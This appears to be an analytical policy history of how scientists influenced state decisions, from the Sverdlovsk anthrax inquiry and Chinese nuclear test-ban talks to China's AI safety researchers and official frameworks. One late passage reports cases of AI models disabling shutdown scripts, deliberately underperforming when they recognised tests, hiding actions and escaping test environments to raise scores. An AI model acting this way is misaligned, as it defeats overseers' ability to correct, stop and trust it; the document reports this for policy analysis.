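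This is good evidence that the contacts helped once access was possible, but the contacts alone had not made it possible. Meselson had assembled teams to visit Sverdlovsk in 1983, 1986 and 1988, each time after an encouraging Soviet response, but none of them got there. He wrote that they succeeded "only after Yeltsin came in". By then Soviet journalists were asking questions too. In August 1990, Zenova (1990) used *Military Secret*, an article in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, to demand an investigation, and Sverdlovsk doctors were publicly questioning the meat story.

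Yeltsin would probably have allowed some kind of inquiry without the academies' talks, since he had already ordered one. But his disarmament committee had still not published the results of its investigation when the *Science* study came out in November 1994. The contacts seem to have mattered most in getting qualified outsiders into the city quickly and finding Russian colleagues to work with them.

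But the contacts had also led respected American scientists to lend credibility to a false story for several years. The damage to policy was probably limited, because the American government kept accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Meselson admitted in the *Science* article that he and his colleagues had found the Soviet account plausible, and he later described it as "entirely wrong". He also argued that the intelligence analysts who had suspected the truth had lacked convincing evidence.

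Access was still limited in the 1990s. Meselson's team interviewed people at the neighbouring army base but not in Compound 19, where five of the dead had lived. When PBS Frontline published Alibek's account of the leak, Russia had still not allowed Western inspectors into the compound.

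## Chinese nuclear scientists and the test ban, 1988–1999

In May 1988, Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford particle physicist and the chairman of CISAC, was in Beijing to propose talks about nuclear weapons. He had spent several years advising the Chinese government on a new particle collider, and he used the standing this gave him to raise arms control. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) reconstructs the visit from his diary. About 30 people came to the meeting, including Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Panofsky brought one American undergraduate to take notes.

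Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away, but Panofsky's friend T. D. Lee knew him. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent Zhu and Lee, then young physicists, to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. American security rules prevented that, so Zhu took a doctorate in nuclear physics and went home. Lee stayed and won a Nobel Prize. He now arranged for Zhu and Panofsky to have lunch. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of forming a Chinese counterpart to CISAC and said he would do his best.

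Zhu needed clearance to open the talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Six Chinese specialists met a CISAC delegation for two days that October. One of them, Hu Side, recalled much later that the group reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky began to tell Zhu what had happened and found him uninterested in the details. The Americans were hearing opinions that Zhu, the head of the weapons programme, had approved, but their own arguments reached him within hours.

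### A new profession inside the weapons laboratories

Zhu first took an interest in arms control to protect China's nuclear weapons programme. In 1963 he wrote a report for the Chinese premier that called the partial test ban "a big scam". The United States and the Soviet Union had already done most of the tests they needed and could continue underground, while China had not yet tested a bomb. In 1986 the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, overruled the heads of the weapons programme and ended Chinese tests in the atmosphere. According to Wang, Zhu and his colleagues learned from this that international politics could suddenly change their work. They also expected the United States, whose warheads were approaching the theoretical limits of design, to press for a ban on all tests.

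They needed people who could follow such proposals and advise on them. Many came from the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which does the theory and computer modelling for Chinese warheads. It belongs to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. The talks with CISAC lapsed after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. In September 1990 Zhu held a meeting to expand the staff working on arms control, and he helped make "arms control physics" a branch of applied physics with its own students. When the talks resumed in California in October 1991, Zhu led a permanent team, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control.

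Pugwash gave some of the same people further practice. Du Xiangwan, who worked under Hu at the institute and later helped lead the Chinese group, represented China at Pugwash seminars in Beijing and knew Panofsky and Frank von Hippel. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the career of Sun Xiangli, who had been a master's student at the institute before she met Siegfried Hecker in 1994. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. Sun later held visiting posts at Stanford and now directs arms-control research at a centre within the weapons academy.

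The Chinese specialists had less freedom than the Americans. All of them worked for the state, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations. At the first meeting Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, but none of the Chinese speakers openly questioned their own government's. One participant asked whether Chinese scientists could speak independently if the state paid for the talks. Panofsky replied that he had faced the same problem with Soviet scientists and still found informal discussions useful.

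It is therefore hard to tell whom the talks persuaded. In California in 1991 Zhu said that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated", which Wang calls a remarkable statement from a man who had spent his career building them. But Zhu went on to ask every nuclear power to promise not to use these weapons first, as China had in 1964, so he could have held these views without having learned anything from CISAC.

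### More tests before the ban

In a hydrogen bomb, a small fission explosion called the primary sets off a much larger second explosion. In October 1988 Hu told the Americans that a treaty limiting tests to 10 kilotons would have little value, because the main difficulty in designing a weapon was the primary, which usually yielded less than that. He said that even a one-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He thought a complete ban would be a real restraint, but did not expect one soon.

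In 1986, anticipating such a ban, Zhu and his colleagues had already convinced the government to speed up underground testing. When the United States proposed a complete ban in 1992, they persuaded the Chinese government to speed up testing again. The new tests helped China make its warheads smaller and lighter. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced within hours that it would stop testing. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, but has not ratified it.

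Negotiations on the treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for digging canals or mines. It also wanted inspections to be harder to launch than the United States did. It dropped its demand for the exception in June 1996, and in August it accepted a compromise requiring 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection.

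Panofsky thought the CISAC talks had probably helped persuade China to give up peaceful explosions when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Chinese negotiators were still asking for them in 1996, so any persuasion was incomplete. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with Panofsky on the subject, changed his mind, but said he had concluded on his own that the explosions would cause unacceptable pollution. Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, counted China's signing of the test ban among the talks' achievements. Both Americans were judging their own work, and the Chinese records that could confirm their claims are closed.

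The scientists' influence is clearest in the two accelerated series of tests. They used their knowledge of foreign arms control to secure more tests before a ban. This may also have made the treaty possible, since a weapons laboratory that has finished its most important tests has less reason to resist a ban. Du described much the same plan to Hecker in March 1994, saying that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests.

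The Chinese scientists were less open about what the tests were for. Hecker visited the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan, in the first week of October 1994. His hosts told him they needed the remaining tests to make their weapons safer. That week, without telling him, the academy exploded a device at the Lop Nur test site in far western China. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, has since concluded that this test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. The safety claim was partly true, because the final test in 1996 used a type of explosive that is much less likely to go off by accident.

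### Learning or adaptation

In the 1980s and 1990s China joined a series of arms-control agreements, though it had earlier dismissed most of them as superpower tricks. In *Learning versus Adaptation*, published in *The China Journal* in 1996, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why. Chinese leaders might have learned, coming to believe that arms races made every country less safe, including their own. Or they might have adapted, pursuing the same goals with new tactics because refusing to join had become awkward. Both explanations predict that China would sign more treaties, so the number it signed cannot show which is right.

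Johnston therefore looked at what Chinese strategists believed and how much the agreements restricted China. The growing community of specialists, with its foreign contacts and new vocabulary, was some evidence for learning. But much Chinese strategic writing still treated military power as the basis of security, and some strategists wanted a larger and more flexible nuclear force. Most of the agreements China had joined also restricted other countries more than China. Johnston concluded that adaptation explained most of the change.

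The test ban was a harder case because it restricted China's own weapons. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, also from 1996, Johnston estimated that China could make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. Whether it did so would depend partly on its commitment to arms-control agreements. China had carried out about 46 tests and the United States 1,054, so a ban would prevent China from catching up in testing experience. Hecker thinks China will still find it difficult, if not impossible, to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s.

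Johnston returned to the treaty in *Social States* (2008). He found no threat or reward large enough to explain why China would accept such a disadvantage, and little sign that its leaders had come to see the ban as good for their security. He attributed the decision to social pressure. China wanted other countries, especially developing ones, to regard it as a responsible great power, and by 1996 it risked standing almost alone against a treaty that most of them supported. This explanation differs from learning because a government can give in to such pressure without changing its beliefs, but it also goes beyond a narrow calculation of military advantage.

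The accelerated tests greatly reduced what China gave up under the treaty, but it still lost the chance to test anything it might want later. The scientists have a smaller role in the social pressure explanation than in Garwin's account. They could tell their leaders how a refusal would look abroad and how many tests they needed first, even if nobody in the leadership adopted CISAC's view of nuclear weapons.

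### The laboratory exchange

American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years before they had a formal programme. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. In the 1960s he had worked in the same Copenhagen research group as a physicist who later worked at Los Alamos, and he had little-known but close ties to the Chinese weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse.

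In a 1994 fax, Yang advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing." Hecker could deal directly with the academy if he came as a scientist, but had to go through the defence science commission in Beijing if he came as an official. The academy's director could approve foreign collaborations himself as long as no foreign officials took part.

Hecker hoped to begin with basic science, as Los Alamos was doing with Russian laboratories, and move on to more sensitive subjects once the two sides trusted each other. But the State Department limited the programme to arms control and non-proliferation. Officials from six parts of the American government supervised it, and no American money went to China. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved, describes these arrangements in *The U.S.-China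 Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. In China, a committee of scientists from the academy, supervised by the defence science commission, approved every contact.

In the largest project, Chinese and American specialists demonstrated how to protect and keep track of nuclear material, using a secure storage room at a civilian institute in Beijing for a week in June 1998. The Chinese provided the building, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. Another project compared ways of tracing radioactive material in the air back to its source, which could help verify the test ban.

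A workshop in August 1997 covered how American weapons scientists help their government decide which exports to control. Eighteen members of the academy travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One representative said afterwards that they were the country's experts on nuclear weapons and that "the government has to listen to us". China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop cannot have inspired them, though it may have helped people apply them.

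The Chinese side refused one proposal that would have supported the test ban more directly. In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint study of seismic signals from mines in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake a mining blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders estimate the power of its past explosions. The fear was reasonable. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Americans visiting Chinese nuclear sites learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels, which later allowed the United States to estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely.

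### Locks on nuclear weapons

During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. Agnew passed on the request, but the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument was also debatable, because the treaty's ban on helping countries make nuclear weapons applies to those that have none, and China had had its own since 1964.

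The United States had treated the Soviet Union differently. In 1962 a senior Defense Department official described the new locks in a public speech, and the Kennedy administration was happy for Moscow to copy the idea. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the two cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Rivalry alone cannot explain the difference, since the United States had at least as much reason to fear the Soviet Union in 1962 as it had to fear China in the 1990s.

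Ding argues that sharing more advanced safety technology takes more trust between the two countries' scientists, because it requires closer contact and reveals more secrets. The first locks were fairly simple devices that engineers could add to an existing weapon. Once Soviet engineers knew the principle, they could design their own without seeing an American warhead. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design. To help another country install one, American engineers may need to know how its warhead works and explain how the lock fits into an American one. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together rather than from documents. American and Russian laboratories built enough trust in the 1990s to cooperate on some of these problems, but American and Chinese laboratories did not.

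Hecker's experience largely supports this. In 1994 he concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a basic safety feature, a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. His Chinese hosts wanted to work on weapon safety, and he recommended it to Washington. American officials kept it out of the programme because they worried about espionage and about China's links with Pakistan and North Korea. He suspected that by then China might have received help with its locks from Russia.

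### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the loss of American missile technology to China, and it soon extended its work to the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

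On 6 March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that investigators suspected a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged Lee with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with spying. He was held in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him on his release. Hecker still considers Lee's security breaches egregious, but says that nobody has proved Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

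A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had acquired classified American weapons information by espionage, and had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also wanted a separate assessment of the contacts between laboratories, which it noted might help with safety and non-proliferation.

The loss of the W-88 information came to light in 1995, before the first joint workshops, so it is hard to blame the exchange for it. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, denies the committee's suggestion that scientists had met without supervision and maintains that the programme had elaborate controls from the beginning.

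The American accusations ended the exchange, though the Chinese government formally cut off contact with the American laboratories. By then Congress and American agencies were also strongly discouraging contact. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons administration, wrote to propose a new start. The Chinese general responsible for weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. Hu Side told Hecker that the wording mattered so much because many Chinese had believed the Cox Report, and the country's weapons pioneers found that even friends and relatives now thought they had stolen their achievements.

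Washington never sent the letter, and the exchange between weapons laboratories did not resume. American laboratories kept helping Chinese civilian institutes protect nuclear material, and the talks with CISAC continued. But Hecker could no longer tell how far the military sites had adopted the same precautions. The Chinese academy also continued to cooperate with Russian weapons laboratories, as it had since 1992, mostly on the science behind the weapons rather than their security.

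### Fang Lizhi

The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, whom Western journalists often called China's Sakharov, had no part in this. As a young man he worked briefly on the theory of nuclear reactors, but he lost the position after a political campaign against intellectuals in 1957. He never designed weapons or advised the leadership on them, so he never had the access that Sakharov gave up for his independence.

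Fang became vice-president of the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, and told students there that democracy was a right rather than a gift from their leaders. After student demonstrations spread from Hefei to other cities in December 1986, the authorities dismissed him and the party expelled him. In January 1989 he wrote an open letter asking Deng to release political prisoners. The next month President George H. W. Bush invited him to a banquet in Beijing, but police stopped him on the way.

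When the army fired on protesters in Beijing that June, Fang and his wife, the physicist Li Shuxian, took refuge in the American embassy. The government issued warrants for their arrest, and they stayed inside for more than a year. It allowed them to leave the country in June 1990, the same month that a group from Los Alamos toured the Lop Nur test site as guests of the Chinese weapons programme. Fang settled in the United States, where he taught physics and campaigned for human rights until his death in 2012.

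## China's AI safety researchers and their access to the state

The Chinese scientists who warn most openly about advanced AI run institutes at state universities, advise ministries and speak at official conferences. Their positions are more like Zhu Guangya's than Fang Lizhi's, though Zhu ran a secret programme and they can speak in public. Some have told audiences in China that AI could wipe out humanity. The government has adopted much of their vocabulary but made few binding rules to match.

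### What the senior scientists have said

Andrew Yao is the most prominent of China's AI safety researchers and the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads a research institute and a college of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2024 Xi Jinping praised his work in a public letter. That July, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews.

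In June 2025 Yao predicted that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. This remark appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging ones.

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a March 2024 interview he said that a superintelligent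 system would "see humans as humans see ants".

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In May 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He has also signed two statements from the IDAIS meetings. When he speaks for himself, he seems more concerned with institutions. In April 2026 he and Zeng joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, while Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented.

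Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, now leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, an evidence review for a group of governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, led the report, and Zeng sat on its expert panel.

### Laboratories, companies and Concordia AI

Most of the technical work takes place at universities and state-backed laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, all test AI models. Their tests cover output that the government considers harmful to China's image and dangerous abilities, such as advising a user on how to make toxic chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this testing is sometimes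 unclear.

Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, connects these groups with each other and with foreigners. It publishes a newsletter in English, tests models and holds a forum at the World AI Conference. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first international report and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety research comes from Concordia. Its reports are detailed and often critical of Chinese models, but it needs to stay on good terms with the authorities.

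In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. It counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The monthly figure almost quadrupled in two years, but the exact rate of growth is uncertain because the first number is a six-month average and the others are single months.

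The test results are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. After Concordia launched a new version of its testing platform in July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though changes to the tests could explain some of the rise. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

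Chinese companies have their own safety staff, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a new safety department in 2026. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed voluntary safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. These are a domestic version of the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, so a foreign norm has entered China, at least on paper. But developers still publish little about risk. In an October 2026 article about Chinese developers, the Russian news site SecurityLab cited a count in which only nine of 857 releases, about 1 per cent, had a public risk assessment before launch.

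### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too, and some of them responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, apparently hoping to become China's national institute.

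The government did not choose between them, and in February 2025 they appeared together as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event during the Paris AI summit. Xue's institute co-hosted the event. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, presented the association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to argue for economic development against the safety specialists.

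They call CnAISDA "more of a coalition" than a new agency because each member keeps its own work and identity. When they wrote in June 2025, it seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" for English readers and after it for Chinese readers.

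CnAISDA can represent China abroad, give foreign institutes someone to contact and advise the government. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do, and it has no known power to compel companies. Working with Americans is difficult, partly because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on a US trade blacklist.

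The arrangement suits the government, which can join international discussions without giving its representatives authority at home. The scientists gain status that may help them elsewhere. Singer and colleagues expect the association's influence to come mainly through its members, who already had their own access to officials.

### Routes to the leadership

Professors at leading Chinese universities often advise senior officials and can do so while continuing their research. Xue has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the science ministry, and Zeng is a member. China's leaders also hear from people with other priorities. Within weeks of DeepSeek's successful release of a new model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Xi and the premier, who wanted AI to revive economic growth.

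The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, also holds study sessions at which a specialist lectures, and it has devoted two of them to AI. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second, in April 2025. The official summary refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Such a session gives a scientist direct access to the few people who can set national policy, which was Evgeny Velikhov's great advantage under Gorbachev. But the leadership chooses the subject and the speaker, and the published summary does not show what the lecturer recommended.

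Chinese AI safety researchers reach the state most regularly through work on technical standards. The committee TC260 writes many of China's AI standards under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet regulator. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the committee's working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards, as Trivium China reported in *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

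TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests countermeasures. The framework is voluntary for companies, but it can quickly lead to binding rules. Four months after the first edition appeared in September 2024, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

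Observers disagree about how much this access achieves. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, concludes that many academic debates seem to have limited influence on policymaking. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation between two American specialists, is somewhat more hopeful, reporting that groups concerned about safety had gained some influence with China's leaders, who had not yet made up their minds.

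### Loss of control in warnings and official texts

One way to test the scientists' influence is to follow a single idea, that people might lose control of AI, from their statements into official documents.

| Date | Statement or document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Zeng and China's ambassador at the UN Security Council | Zeng spoke of extinction; the ambassador wanted people to be able to "press the stop button" |
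| July 2024 | Yao's speech in Shanghai | Humans could be "eliminated" |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Central Committee | A call for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it should cover |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | A call to prevent autonomous AI from rivalling human control |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
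| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or improve themselves |

The wording of Framework 1.0 comes from ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

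The link is clearest in the 2021 norms. Xue, a scholar who worried about loss of control, chaired the committee that published them and so helped put the principle into an official text. Xi used almost the same words in July 2026, when he said that AI must be "always under human control", but the phrase is simple enough that officials could have thought of it themselves.

There is also good evidence that scientists helped write the frameworks. The acknowledgements in Framework 2.0 name research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement of Framework 3.0, says that research institutes and companies helped draft that version. Neither list shows who proposed the passages on loss of control, or whether anyone objected.

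Timing is the only evidence that scientists influenced the Politburo session and Xi's speech. Singer and colleagues write that a speech by Xi suggests the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership. That is a reasonable guess, but no published record shows Xi or another leader using a particular scientist's argument to make a decision.

Some of the wording evidently went the other way, with specialists repeating a phrase the leaders had already approved. The Politburo's formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response appears in Xi's 2026 speech, in the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) chair's statement and then in Framework 3.0.

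TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains technical detail that someone with specialist knowledge must have supplied. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an order to stop. It also describes models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and others that broke out of their test environments into real external systems to improve their scores. The framework also discusses whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control. It attributes the cases of misbehaviour to industry reports rather than to Yao or Zeng.

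New evidence about the models may have mattered more than the scientists' warnings. In late 2025 the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models accepted that loss of control was a risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), Chinese experts cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report the next month when they argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. That September Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of loss of control.

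The citation shows that people giving policy advice found a report useful that Chinese scientists had helped to produce. But Mythos might have alarmed Beijing even without the report, just as economic decline might have pushed Soviet leaders towards restraint regardless of who advised them. The party also has its own reason to worry because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escapes human control would escape the party's control too.

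### Conviction, diplomacy or censorship

Yao and Zeng probably mean what they say. They have repeated their warnings for years, and Yao gave his starkest one in Shanghai, at a conference meant to promote Chinese AI. Some official work also seems sincere. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, which would have been a better place to impress foreigners. Ten days after the release, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers.

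But scientists can be sincere while the government uses them for its own purposes. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Some critics go further and expect Beijing to use talks about AI as cover for complaints about American export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* concedes that they may be right. Framework 3.0 gives them some support, because its list of safety risks includes countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

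In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies around the world slow down in developing the most advanced AI, with China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering". Later that month, on a visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Lee (2026) discusses the apparent contradiction in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants controls but suspects that a slowdown designed by American companies would keep China behind. They are equally compatible if Beijing likes to talk about safety only as long as doing so requires no concessions.

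A third view is that Chinese officials mostly mean something else by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and for the party it includes political security. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to assess its safety, mainly by checking for politically sensitive content. Enforcement has also concentrated on content. In 2026, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Cyberspace Administration penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks about catastrophic risks but argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Foreigners who hear an official promise safe AI may overestimate how much they agree.

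All three accounts are probably true of different people. The scientists care about preventing catastrophe, the diplomats about China's standing, and the internet regulator primarily about content. A safety norm depends on which concern prevails when they conflict. The clearest evidence that safety had prevailed would be a rule that set back a leading company. If a Chinese model passed every political test but resisted shutdown in a trial, and the regulator kept it off the market, neither diplomacy nor censorship would easily explain the decision.

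No such case is known, and several recent decisions have instead favored industry. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions left out requirements that industry would have found hard to meet. Companies register voluntarily for CAICT's safety evaluations. Even Framework 3.0 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority".

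Some companies have voluntarily limited how they release their models. In August 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run and modify it. A Concordia researcher said it was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights were public by late October. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that DeepSeek has since set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

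These decisions are hard to explain as censorship, since the main worry about GLM-5.3 was hacking. They may still have been driven more by national advantage than by fear of catastrophe. Ma also reports that another developer, MiniMax, removed some abilities from the public version of its model M4 and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including tools for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A state that wanted to keep powerful tools for itself would do the same. Limits on what companies may build or use inside China would therefore be better evidence of concern about safety than limits on exports.

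The government may soon have to decide whether to restrict open-weight models. Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving away their weights, which nobody can recall after release. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought regulation might soon change. In November, officials said they were preparing safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment (AiSeek, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, 2026). If these standards include compulsory tests for loss of control, with consequences for failing, the scientists' case will have influenced policy much more than it has so far.

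### Subjects the researchers avoid

Chinese researchers can discuss human extinction more freely than Chinese politics. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, published a personal essay about living with superhuman AI. He wrote that society might move towards communism or a world ruled by a few technology companies. He stopped after a sentence or two on communism, explaining that he was "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He then wrote at length that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. Zhang (2026), who translates the essay in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls Liu's warning about Anthropic "shockingly forthright".

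The senior scientists seem to observe a similar limit. In their best-known warnings, Yao and Zeng talk about superintelligent machines and malicious users, not what the Chinese government might do with AI. A Chinese researcher could hardly argue in public that the party's control of a very powerful system would be dangerous, or that the state should stop using AI for censorship and surveillance. Military AI is probably almost as difficult to discuss, beyond the general calls for caution that Chinese diplomats already make. Researchers who depend on official approval for their posts, and in some cases for permission to travel, have little reason to test these limits.

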